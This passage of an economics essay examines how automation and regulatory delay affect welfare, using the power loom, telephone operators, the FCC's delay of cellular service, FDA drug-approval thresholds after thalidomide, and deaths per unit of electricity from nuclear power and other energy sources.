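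Bastiat's example of Goodfellow, who saves a franc and spends it elsewhere, gives the opposite result from Ricardo's because the saved franc can hire somebody at once, while the money in Ricardo's example is tied up in the machine. Ricardo still opposed state discouragement of machinery because he expected it to send capital abroad.

Acemoglu and Johnson think that the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. He had joined a parliamentary committee on poor relief in 1819 and would have heard how little many workers earned. They admit that nobody has found exactly when he changed his view. The economist John Barton had made a similar argument to him in 1817, but Ricardo rejected it at the time.

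Acemoglu and Johnson's argument starts from the difference between average output per worker and what one more worker would add. A nearly automatic mill has very high output per worker, but its owner gains almost nothing by hiring another person, so there is no reason for wages to rise. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that workers gain when technology also creates new tasks for them and when they have enough power to claim a share, and they apply the same reasoning to AI. In Britain both conditions became common only after about 1850, as railways and heavy industry created new kinds of jobs and workers gained votes and union rights. Because these changes happened at about the same time, the British record cannot show how much each one mattered.

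### The telephone operators

The power loom's effect is hard to isolate because the loom reached a whole industry during a war and a population boom. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied a technology whose timing makes its effect much easier to isolate. In 1920, American telephone companies employed large numbers of young women to connect calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next two decades, more than half of the network changed to dial telephones, which let callers connect their own calls. Each exchange switched over in a few minutes, and cities did so in different years.

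Feigenbaum and Gross studied 2,846 smaller cities, of which 261 had introduced dial service by 1940. They used census records and public family trees to trace women over ten years, even if they had married and changed their names. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that had not, and with similar working women from the same neighbourhood. The comparison with neighbours helped account for a weak local economy, and the comparison with other cities helped account for operators leaving the job everywhere.

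Women who already had the job did worse. Ten years later, they were less likely to be operators or to be working at all, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Older women in particular left the workforce. The average effect was limited because turnover was as high as 40% a year, so many operators would have left anyway. The loss was greater for those who had wanted a career.

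Younger women entering work fared better. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city switched, but the share of young women with jobs did not fall. More of them became secretaries, at similar pay, or worked in restaurants, which often paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that wages in general fell, although wage data for the period are sparse. New jobs made up for less of the loss in cities that depended on manufacturing or during the Great Depression.

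Over the same ten years, automation could do lasting damage to the women it displaced without apparent harm to a city's employment rate, so a study of employment rates alone would have missed that damage.

### Whether a larger total settles the matter

Banning the power loom would probably have been a mistake. Crafts estimates that, under earlier conditions, Britain's population growth between 1770 and 1820 would have cut real wages by about 25%. Instead, they rose by about 12%. The power loom can't have contributed much to that rise, since it wove so little cloth before 1820, but a country that routinely blocked such machines would have had less economic growth to support a larger population.

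Allen's model suggests that others could have shared the weavers' loss with little effect on investment. The model also provides the best argument that the weavers had to bear it alone, because profits paid for the investment that eventually raised wages, and taking money from factory owners would have slowed it. But in 1830, raising the pay of 240,000 weavers from 75 pence a week to the 99 they had earned in 1820 would have cost about £1.2 million a year, or 0.4% of national output. If the money had come entirely from profits, of which owners saved a fifth, investment would have fallen by less than 1%.

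Restoring the 1806 wage of 240 pence would have cost about £8.6 million a year, or nearly 3% of output, and reduced investment by about 5%. The case for doing so is much weaker, because 1806 was close to the top of a boom that spinning machines had created. Either guarantee would have drawn still more people into a dying trade, so any compensation would have had to go only to existing weavers.

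## The mobile telephone and the value of goods that do not yet exist

Buyers of cotton cloth could compare its price before and after the power loom, but no such comparison is possible for a product that is not yet on sale. Forecasters have to guess who would want the product, and if a regulator delays it, the loss does not appear in official statistics.

Even after the product arrives, price indices miss much of its value because they only track its price from then on. If a telephone service starts at $100 a month and later costs $50, an index can count the $50 saving, but not the gain to somebody who would have paid $300 on the first day. In 1996, Americans had about 42 million cellular phones, but the official price index for telephone service still left them out (Hausman 1997, *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*). The index showed prices rising by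 8.5% between 1988 and 1996. The economist Jerry Hausman found that they fell by about 10% when cellular service and voice mail were included. His correction is probably too large for an index of consumer prices, because it includes the gains of business customers.

### From proposal to first service

AT&T, which ran more than 80% of the American telephone system, began offering car telephones in 1946. One powerful transmitter covered a whole city, and each channel could carry only one call at a time within about 50 miles. New York and its suburbs could carry only about 40 calls at once, and customers could wait years for service. Engineers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories proposed dividing a city into cells a few miles across, each with a weak transmitter, so that many callers could use the same channel at once. The system would pass a call from one cell to the next as the car moved.

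The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates radio frequencies, refused AT&T's requests for channels in 1947 and 1958. It instead reserved a large block for new television stations. The stations fell short of its hopes, and in 1968 it opened an inquiry into moving some of the block to mobile radio. AT&T submitted a detailed plan in December 1971 and expected to offer service within about five years, according to Frenkiel (2010), an engineer who helped write it.

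Broadcasters wanted to keep the frequencies. The small companies that competed with AT&T in car telephones feared that it would drive them out, and Motorola, the main supplier of private radio systems, disputed AT&T's engineering calculations for years. As *A Brief History of Mobile Communications* notes, the future customers had no lobby, because most of them had never heard of the service. This case fits Olson's theory of small, organised groups much better than the power loom does.

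But the worry about monopoly was reasonable. Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* describes how the FCC first planned a single system in each city, run by the telephone company. After a court challenge and a congressional inquiry, it settled on two competing systems. AT&T estimated that giving each system fewer frequencies would raise the cost per user from about $650 to $1,600, though it had an interest in a high figure.

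A trial in Chicago began serving paying customers in December 1978, but the FCC's delay in making final rules kept it at about 2,000 customers for nearly five years. Tokyo got a commercial system in 1979, and the first in the United States opened in Chicago on 13 October 1983.

### The forecast of 900,000

In the best-known version of the story, told in WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, AT&T hired the consultancy McKinsey in 1980 to estimate how many Americans would have cellular phones in 2000. McKinsey estimated 900,000, and AT&T lost interest. The actual number was about 109 million, some 120 times the estimate.

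Other accounts disagree about who made the forecast and what it covered. So What?'s newsletter item *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* describes it as McKinsey's estimate of the world market. Sisodia, writing about a decade after the forecast, credited it to Bell Laboratories and described it as a forecast for the United States. The most specific account, an unsigned company history titled *McCaw/AT&T History*, traces the 900,000 figure to an AT&T filing with the FCC that the cable television owner Craig McCaw came across in 1981. Hausman separately reports that, around the time of its break-up in 1984, AT&T predicted about one million subscribers in 1999.

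AT&T therefore most likely had a forecast of about a million. McKinsey's part is less certain, although AT&T could have filed a figure its consultants supplied. Neither Hausman nor the company history explains how the number was calculated.

Other early forecasts varied widely. The Chicago trial led to a common estimate that 2% of the population would subscribe, or about 4.6 million people at the time, roughly five times the famous figure. Motorola was more pessimistic, projecting 207,399 phones in ten large markets for 2000, according to a 1980 table reproduced in Time's *Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be in 2000*. Even if those markets had only a tenth of the country's phones, the projection was about 50 times too low.

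Forecasts for the first few months were much better. Davis cites a survey of 27 new systems whose subscriber numbers after six months were 14% above forecast. Companies could judge how many executives and builders would want a car telephone soon, but they could not foresee how cheap and small the phones would become, or that teenagers would carry them.

The claim that the forecast made AT&T abandon cellular phones is the weakest part of the story. AT&T kept pressing for licences and set up a subsidiary to build a national network. It lost that business when it settled a government antitrust case by giving up its local telephone companies. Gregson (2001), in *Breaking Ma Bell*, found three competing explanations: low forecasts, a strategic choice to concentrate on other markets, and a belief that the government would not let AT&T keep cellular. A government lawyer recalled that the settlement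 did not mention cellular, and that AT&T's executives decided in a huddle at the press conference to hand it to the local companies.

McCaw read the same forecast and started buying licences, which then cost about $4.50 per person in the area they covered. In 1989 his company paid about $350 per person for a rival's licences. AT&T returned to the business in 1994 by buying McCaw's company for $11.5 billion.

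### Deriving the gain from a demand curve

Economists can value a new product after it appears by estimating its consumer surplus. To do this, they need its price, the quantity sold and the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%.

Call the price *p*, the quantity *q* and the size of the elasticity *e*. If demand is a straight line, every extra dollar on the price drives away the same number of buyers, *eq*/*p*. All *q* buyers will have gone once the price has risen by *q* divided by *eq*/*p*, which is *p*/*e*. The keenest buyer would therefore have paid *p*/*e* more than the actual price, and the least keen would have paid nothing more. The average gain is half of *p*/*e*, and the total for *q* buyers is

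consumer surplus = *pq*/(2*e*).

Suppose 100 people buy a product at $10 and the elasticity is 2. A price rise of 10%, or $1, would lose 20 buyers, and at that rate a rise of $5 would lose all of them. The average buyer therefore gains $2.50 from buying at $10, and the group gains $250, which is 10 × 100 ÷ (2 × 2).

Hausman's figures for cellular service in 1996 were 42 million subscribers and an average bill of $48.84 a month, or about $24.6 billion a year in total. He estimated the elasticity at 0.51 from prices and subscriber numbers in the thirty largest metropolitan areas between 1989 and 1993. Strong demand can itself raise prices, so he used an instrumental variable approach, like the one in the study of AI in factories, that relied partly on prices in other cities. The formula gives 24.6 ÷ (2 × 0.51), or about $24 billion a year. Hausman's own straight-line figure is $24.2 billion.

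Demand need not follow a straight line. If the elasticity is the same at every price, demand follows a curve that never reaches zero, because a few people will pay almost any price. When *e* is greater than 1, the surplus on that curve is *pq*/(*e* − 1). In the example with 100 buyers, this is $1,000 instead of $250, although the price, the sales and the effect of a small price change are the same for both curves. When *e* is 1 or less, the surplus is infinite.

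Hausman's main estimate used the second kind of curve. With an elasticity of 0.51, the full calculation would have given an infinite gain, so he measured only the gain since 1985, when his subscriber data began. He estimated that gain at $49.8 billion a year, with a standard error of $22.6 billion.

### What the delay cost

Hausman estimated the cost of delay under three assumptions by calculating what consumers would have gained in 1983 if cellular service had already been available for ten years.

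| Assumption about 1983 | Consumers' loss in that year, in 1994 dollars |
|---|---|
| Same price and number of customers as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50% higher, with fewer customers as a result | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50% higher and demand half as strong | $16.7 billion |

He estimated the total loss from the delay at close to $100 billion. An earlier study by Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley (1991) had estimated $85 billion.

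Voice mail was a smaller case. In 1981 the FCC refused to let AT&T offer it as part of ordinary telephone service, fearing that the company would subsidise it with money from local calls. A court order then barred the local companies from offering it until 1988. They introduced it in 1990, which Hausman reckoned was five to seven years late. He estimated the gain to consumers at $1.27 billion a year if the demand line was curved and about $480 million if it was straight. He put the possible harm from the subsidies at less than $100,000. Hausman was not a neutral observer, since he had testified for the local telephone companies in a separate FCC case about prices, but he published his method in enough detail for others to criticise it.

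In a comment printed with Hausman's article, the economist Ariel Pakes objected that measuring a new product's value means adding up demand over prices that nobody has charged, so the result depends mostly on the assumed shape of the demand curve. He added that the data did not show that demand curved the way Hausman assumed. He still found the estimates that assumed a straight-line demand curve believable, because it was hard to imagine that the keenest business user would refuse to pay more than $100 a month.

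Hausman seems to have made an arithmetic error when he tried to raise his lower estimate to $31 billion. He described $97.09 a month as the price at which nobody would subscribe, and called it too low because some customers were already paying $125. But $97.09 fits the formula only as *p*/*e*, the gap between the actual price and the price at which nobody would subscribe. The latter is then about $146, which is above $125, so the straight-line estimate of about $24 billion does not need to be raised.

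A larger doubt is whether service could have begun in 1973, as Hausman assumed. AT&T's own schedule implied a start in about 1976, and Japan, which did not have to wait for the FCC, started in 1979. The delay was therefore between four and ten years.

Early service would also have been expensive. Gregory Rosston, an FCC economist who commented on the article, noted that a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so assuming a price only 50% higher was probably too optimistic. The United States did not reach one million subscribers until 1987 and about five million until 1990. If growth had to wait for cheap electronics, an earlier start would have served only a few wealthy users. At Hausman's straight-line rate of about $575 per customer a year, a million customers would have gained less than $600 million a year, or less than $6 billion over ten years, which is far below $100 billion.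 But an earlier start might have made handsets cheaper sooner, and the first customers probably valued the service more than the average one. The delay almost certainly cost consumers billions of dollars, but the $100 billion figure requires a mass market that 1970s technology probably could not have supplied.

Rosston also pointed out that the FCC's decisions of 1974 and 1975 would have allowed only one operator in each city. By deciding later, the FCC gave customers a choice of two. The calculation should include that benefit too, though Hausman did not estimate it.

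### Goods that never appear

In *New Goods, Old Theory, and the Welfare Costs of Trade Restrictions* (1994), the economist Paul Romer argued that the usual estimates of what a tariff costs leave out goods that never reach a market, because they assume that the range of goods on sale stays the same. Under that assumption, a tariff only makes people buy a little less of each import, and the loss as a share of national income is roughly the square of the tariff rate, so a 10% tariff costs about 1%.

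A company that wants to sell in a new country has fixed costs, such as setting up distribution. A tariff reduces its income there, so some products no longer cover those costs and are not sold there. Buyers then lose the whole consumer surplus on each missing product. In Romer's model the loss can reach twice the tariff rate, or 20% of national income for a 10% tariff. The 20% is an extreme case, so his argument is strongest as a reason to doubt the conventional estimate of 1%.

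### The Picturephone

AT&T made the opposite mistake with the Picturephone, a telephone with a small television screen. It demonstrated the device at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and began selling the service in Pittsburgh in 1970 at $160 a month. Its executives expected a million sets to be in use by 1980. The service never had more than a few hundred subscribers, and AT&T gave up during the 1970s. Hausman lists attempts at video telephones by AT&T and MCI in the 1990s among the industry's failures.

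The FCC also overestimated a new service when it expected the new television channels to bring cultural and educational programmes. That mistake helped to delay the mobile telephone, because the television stations held the frequencies that AT&T wanted.

The mobile telephone is a poor guide to how forecasts usually go wrong, since people repeat the 900,000 figure because the phone succeeded. Early forecasts almost always look too low for products that billions of people now own and too high for products that failed. Few people remember the failures, so forecasters seem to usually underestimate demand. Finding the average error requires surveys of many projects, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

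## Drug approval after thalidomide

Officials who delayed the mobile telephone received little blame, because few people missed a service they had never used. Drug regulators receive far more blame, but mostly for the drugs they approve. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell, has worked under that pressure since 1962.

### Frances Kelsey and the 1962 law

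The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell asked the FDA for permission to sell it. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor who had joined the agency a month earlier.

The law at the time dated from 1938, when Congress acted after a poisonous liquid medicine had killed about 100 people. Companies had to show that a drug was safe, and they could start selling it if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Kelsey thought the safety evidence was poor, so she sent the application back several times, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the British Medical Journal from a doctor who had seen nerve damage in long-term users, and she asked for evidence that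 thalidomide would not harm a fetus. The company had none, and it complained to her superiors.

In November 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe limb deformities in newborns. By the usual estimate, it injured about 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died soon after birth. The FDA counted 17 affected births among Americans. Some of the mothers had taken tablets that Richardson-Merrell had given to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called trials.

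Correct decisions to reject a drug usually go unnoticed, but Americans could see in Europe the harm Kelsey had spared them. The Washington Post put her on its front page in July 1962, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings for years on drug prices, advertising and weak evidence that medicines worked, but they had not led to a law. That October Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments.

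The amendments required companies to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled investigations that a drug works. For decades the FDA generally took this to mean two successful trials. Congress also stopped applications from being approved automatically after 60 days and tightened the rules for experimental drugs.

The efficacy requirement addressed a different problem from the one thalidomide caused. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, and Kelsey had blocked its approval under the old safety law. The disaster created support for the requirement, but the number of children the drug injured does not measure what the requirement achieved.

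### Who gets the blame

Patients harmed by a drug the FDA approved can be identified from their medical records, and they can sue. But patients who die because the FDA rejected a good drug die of the disease they already had, and neither their families nor their doctors know that the drug would have saved them. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count.

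Even an official who is neither timid nor selfish may err towards rejection in this position, because asking for another study is always defensible and postpones a decision that might end their career.

Patients can also press for approval when they know which drugs they are waiting for. By the late 1980s people with AIDS were following individual drugs through trials, and in October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters. That year the agency issued rules that let it judge drugs for life-threatening diseases more flexibly. Patients who share a fatal diagnosis and know of a specific drug can organise, as Olson's theory of small groups predicts, but people who will develop a disease in ten years can't.

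### An example with 100 drugs

Suppose companies test 100 candidate drugs, of which 10 work and 90 do nothing. Each drug gets one trial, which compares treated patients with a control group. Chance alone produces some difference between the groups, so the regulator sets a threshold that the difference must exceed. A common threshold lets a useless drug pass 2.5% of the time. The chance that an effective drug passes is called the trial's power, which is 80% in a typical design.

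If the regulator instead let useless drugs pass 10% of the time, a drug would have to beat the control group by only 1.28 standard errors (the usual size of chance variation in the result), rather than 1.96. With the same number of patients, power would then rise to about 94% for a drug whose true effect is 2.8 standard errors.

| | 2.5% false-positive rate | 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
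| Useless drugs approved, out of 90 | 2.25 | 9 |
| Effective drugs approved, out of 10 | 8 | 9.4 |
| Effective drugs rejected, out of 10 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Useless drugs as a share of approvals | 22% | 49% |

The looser rule approves 6.75 more useless drugs and about 1.36 more good ones. It is better only if rejecting a good drug does more than about five times as much harm as approving a useless one (6.75 ÷ 1.36). At that ratio, a threshold of about 5% does better than either rule.

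The result depends heavily on how many of the candidates work. If 50 of the 100 do, the looser rule approves 3.75 more useless drugs and 6.8 more good ones, so it is better even if rejecting a good drug does little more than half as much harm as approving a useless one. No single false-positive rate can suit both a field where most ideas fail and one where scientists understand the disease well.

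The same arithmetic shows how blame can distort drug approval. Suppose again that 10 of 100 drugs are effective, and that rejecting a good drug harms patients five times as much as approving a useless one. An official who weighs the two harms correctly chooses the 5% threshold and rejects about 1.2 of the 10 good drugs. An official who feels only a tenth of the harm from a rejection, because nobody complains about it, chooses a threshold of about 0.75% and rejects about 3.6 of the 10. His record looks excellent because he approves fewer than one useless drug.

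Besides wasting money, useless drugs may have side effects or keep patients from better treatment. A looser threshold would also encourage companies to test weaker candidates. A smaller share of the drugs tested would then work, and the looser rule would perform worse than it does in the table.

### Peltzman's estimate

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the 1962 law. His counts, reproduced in Stanford University course notes, show that new chemical entities (drugs built on a compound that nobody has sold before) averaged 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

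*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) estimated how much of the fall in new drugs was due to the 1962 law. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed the marked reduction to the cost of complying. He then looked for a benefit. If exaggerated claims had been misleading doctors before 1962, sales of many new drugs should have dropped once doctors had tried them, and the law should have made such drops rarer. He found little sign of this.

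Peltzman valued the missing drugs by their consumer surplus and concluded that the loss far exceeded the money saved on useless ones, with a net effect like a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine, put the net cost at $300 to 400 million a year.

A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes policy specialists' response to such studies as "exceedingly chilly". Economists also disputed the analysis, and McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it under the same title in the same journal.

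The argument's weakest assumption is that sales reveal whether a drug works. Many illnesses improve without treatment, and a doctor with a few dozen patients can't tell a modest benefit from luck, which is why scientists run controlled trials. After 1962 the FDA reviewed the medicines it had allowed since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. These had stayed on sale without good evidence that they worked, so experience was removing useless drugs slowly at best.

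The fall in new drugs has other possible causes. Thalidomide made companies and doctors more cautious everywhere, and researchers may have used up the easiest discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s. Economists tested these explanations by comparing the United States with Britain, where companies drew on the same science under lighter rules. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened without the new American rules, those rules roughly doubled the cost of each new drug. That effect is large, but smaller than the threefold fall the two countries shared.

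### Drugs that reached Britain first

Britain set up a voluntary system of safety checks in the early 1960s and did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs that entered Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. Drugs available only in Britain outnumbered those available only in the United States by nearly four to one. Critics of the FDA called the difference the drug lag.

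The most striking example was practolol, a beta blocker, a type of drug that slows the heart. British doctors could prescribe it from 1970, and Wardell estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year. The FDA never approved it. But in the mid-1970s its maker withdrew practolol from general use in Britain because it had damaged patients' eyes, skin and abdominal lining, in some cases fatally.

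Practolol is therefore evidence for both sides. If the FDA had approved it as Britain did, some Americans would have lost their sight, and others would probably have survived heart attacks. Other beta blockers protected the heart without this side effect, but the FDA did not approve one for heart-attack survivors until 1981. Whether rejecting practolol was right depends on how soon a safer substitute could have been ready, so counting the drugs that arrived late is not enough to determine how much harm the lag did.

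### Setting the threshold by disease

If the harm from each of the two errors depends on the disease, the threshold should too. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated thresholds for 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States. They and Leah Isakov later published the work in a journal (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat 2019).

Montazerhodjat and Lo used Bayesian decision analysis, which combines the chance that a drug works with the harm each kind of error would do. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects for no benefit, while rejecting an effective one leaves them with the disease, which does more harm when the disease is deadlier. They took the severity of each disease from a national study of the burden of disease in 2010, then looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm.

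For pancreatic cancer, which was usually fatal and had no good treatment, the best false-positive rate was 27.9%, about eleven times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2%, so the usual standard was too lax. These results suggest that much of the error comes from applying one number to very different diseases, rather than from officials' fear of approving drugs, which would make the standard too strict for every disease.

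But the thresholds are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. In the worked example, a 27.9% threshold would be the best choice only if rejecting a good drug did about 90 times as much harm as approving a useless one. If half of the candidates worked, the ratio would be about 10 to 1. Most candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer have failed, which is a reason to set a stricter threshold than one based on the disease's death rate alone. Approving a weak drug can also make later research harder, because patients who can get it from their doctor have less reason to join a trial.

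### Faster reviews after 1992

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to review deadlines. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

Several quickly approved drugs then turned out to cause serious harm. The FDA approved the diabetes drug Rezulin in January 1997 after a review of about six months. It caused liver failure in some patients, and the British distributor withdrew it that December, but Americans could still buy it until March 2000. The painkiller Vioxx also had a six-month review and went on sale in 1999. Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, and the Senate held a hearing within two months. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that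 Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

These cases do not show that speed was the cause. Trials before approval usually involve a few thousand people, and if none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. A reviewer who spends another year on the same data will not find a side effect that did not occur in the trials. The auditors calculated that safety problems had led companies to withdraw 3.1% of the new drugs approved between 1985 and 1992, and 3.5% of those approved between 1993 and 2000. The difference is small, though companies later withdrew more of the newer drugs.

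More detailed studies have had different results. The economist Mary Olson found that drugs with shorter reviews had more reports of serious side effects, even after she accounted for differences between drugs and patients. In 2008, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn or need a severe new warning than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the corrections weakened the result. Carpenter's finding concerns rushed decisions, so it would be a stronger argument against hard deadlines than against hiring more reviewers.

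The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs through faster reviews was worth the equivalent of well over 100,000 years of life, while harm from drugs later withdrawn took away at most about 56,000. But they derived the gain from drug sales and converted the money into years of life, so that estimate depends on patients and insurers having paid for drugs that worked. Their estimate of harm leaves out side effects of drugs that stayed on the market. The gain probably outweighs the harm, but the gap between the two numbers makes this look much more certain than it is.

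### One trial instead of two

Since 1997, Congress had allowed the FDA to accept one trial with supporting evidence. In February 2026 two FDA leaders, Vinay Prasad and the commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that this would be the default in a medical journal article, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. They acknowledged that a second trial cuts the chance of approving an inert substance from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they argued that companies now know far more about how a drug works before they test it, so fewer candidates are inert. A single late-stage trial can also cost $30 million to $150 million and take years.

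In the example with 100 drugs, regulators who required two trials would approve almost no useless drugs, compared with 2.25 under a one-trial rule. But an effective drug would have only a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of succeeding in both trials, so regulators would reject 3.6 good drugs instead of 2. One trial is better if rejecting a good drug is at least 1.4 times as bad as approving a useless one, even before counting the time and money saved. If half of the candidates work, that threshold falls to about 0.15. Prasad and Makary's argument is strongest where the biology is well understood. It is weak for drugs whose mechanism is vague, and they reserved the right to ask for two trials in those cases.

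The change is smaller than it sounds, because more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had already reached the market on one pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) found that approvals since 2017 had most often rested on a single study, and he was worried about the strength of that evidence.

The FDA set out the details in June 2026 in a draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). A company can rely on one trial in two main ways. It can add strong confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. It can also run a trial that is highly persuasive by itself, with a meaningful outcome such as survival, few missing data and consistent results across groups of patients, in which case early laboratory and clinical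 findings may be enough support.

In the draft, the FDA also adopts the reasoning behind the worked example, writing that the risk of a wrong conclusion depends on the prior chance that the drug works, the trial's power and its false-positive rate. When the prior chance is low, a 2.5% threshold may be too loose for a single trial. When a disease is severe, rare or untreatable, the agency may accept a higher false-positive rate, weighing the extra uncertainty against the risk of rejecting or delaying an effective treatment. It noted that many such patients are willing to accept less certainty in return for earlier access. But the draft contains no numbers for these adjustments, so reviewers could still apply them unevenly.

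The law has not changed, and the guidance is not binding. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial. Comments on the draft guidance were due by 22 September. In October the agency announced an initiative to rethink how companies develop drugs for rare diseases.

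The same leaders were also attacked for rejecting drugs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that more than half a dozen companies working on rare or hard-to-treat diseases had received rejections or requests for more studies. Prasad lost his post twice in less than a year after angering specialty drugmakers and patient groups, according to Fortune (2026), and Makary left in May. In a statement for a July hearing, a member of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) criticised the FDA for demanding a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder.

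Schmidt could not make his complaint today, at least about diseases with organised patients and investors, because the FDA is now blamed for rejecting drugs. But some of those drugs may not work. BioSpace's *RFK Jr. defends Makary, claims pharma 'owns' Congress and media* reported that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., defended the rejection of a Replimune cancer drug by telling lawmakers that every FDA panel had found it ineffective. The company had no randomised trial, and all its patients had also received another cancer drug, so nobody could separate the effects of the two drugs. Pressure to approve such drugs would correct the bias against approval only if the drugs worked.

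The FDA plans to collect more data on medicines after approval, which should reveal some of the drugs it should not have approved. It will have no further data on the drugs it rejects unless another country approves them or their makers pay for another trial.

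## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

The main health benefit of nuclear power is harder to notice than the benefit lost when the FDA rejects a drug, because a rejected drug has a name and a maker who will complain. Coal-fired power stations release fine particles and gases that raise the risk of heart and lung disease over a wide area, while a working reactor releases almost none. Running a reactor instead of a coal plant therefore saves lives, but nobody can identify the people saved.

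The air is cleaner from the day a reactor replaces coal, so the timing part of the asymmetry claim fits nuclear power badly. But nuclear accidents are far easier to see than the benefits of nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, though nobody died directly and later studies found no clear effect on health. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within 14 months every reactor in Japan had stopped, and Germany had decided to close all its reactors by 2022.

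### Deaths per unit of electricity

Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares sources by the deaths they cause per terawatt-hour, about the amount of electricity 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 25 | Model of air pollution in Europe, plus accidents |
| Oil | 18 | Same |
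| Gas | 3 | Same |
| Hydropower | 1.3 | Accident records, 1965–2021 |
| Wind | 0.04 | Accident records, 1990–2013 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | Deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima |
| Solar | 0.02 | Accident records, 1990–2013 |

Researchers estimate coal's death toll by calculating how much a power station adds to the pollution people breathe, then applying the rise in death rates that health studies associate with that much pollution. The coal figure dates from 2007 and is probably too low for the world as a whole, because newer research finds pollution more harmful and many plants outside Europe are dirtier than European ones. Our World in Data suggests a global average between 93 and 224 deaths per terawatt-hour.

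Our World in Data assumes that Chernobyl caused 433 deaths and Fukushima 2,314. It calculates nuclear power's death rate by dividing the total by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that reactors produced between 1965 and 2021. The evacuation caused all but one of the Fukushima deaths, so most of the deaths counted in the rate were not caused by radiation.

The Chernobyl figure of 433 deaths is more controversial. According to Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?*, 30 workers and firefighters died in the explosion or soon afterwards. Another 19 people survived radiation sickness but had died by 2006, mostly of other causes. The other 384 are an upper estimate of thyroid cancer deaths among people who were children in 1986, many of whom had drunk contaminated milk. The total leaves out deaths from any other cancers in the wider population.

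Whether Chernobyl caused any cancer deaths among people who received very small doses of radiation depends on the effects of such doses. Under the linear no-threshold model, any dose, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. IARC's *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (2018), a briefing from the World Health Organization's cancer agency, applies the model to 570 million people. Their average dose from the accident over twenty years was 0.5 millisieverts, and they received about 20 millisieverts from natural sources in the same period. The model predicts about 16,000 cancer deaths by 2065, with a range from 6,700 to 38,000.

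The estimated number of deaths depends on the total dose and the assumed number of deaths per person-sievert. Multiplying the population by the average dose gives about 285,000 person-sieverts, so 16,000 deaths implies roughly 0.056 deaths per person-sievert. A report summarised by the anti-nuclear group WISE used 400,000 person-sieverts and an assumed 0.1 deaths per person-sievert, which gives 40,000 deaths. The often-quoted figures of 4,000 and 9,000 deaths come from the same kind of model as IARC's but cover only the 600,000 most exposed people and about six million people in the contaminated regions, respectively.

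Cancer statistics can't show whether the predicted 16,000 deaths occurred, because they would be about 0.01% of Europe's cancer deaths over the period. Even in the contaminated regions, the model predicts an increase of only about 1%, which would be easy to miss. Our World in Data notes that cancer rates in Ukraine were no higher near the site and takes this as a sign that very low doses may be harmless, but the rates could look the same if the model were right.

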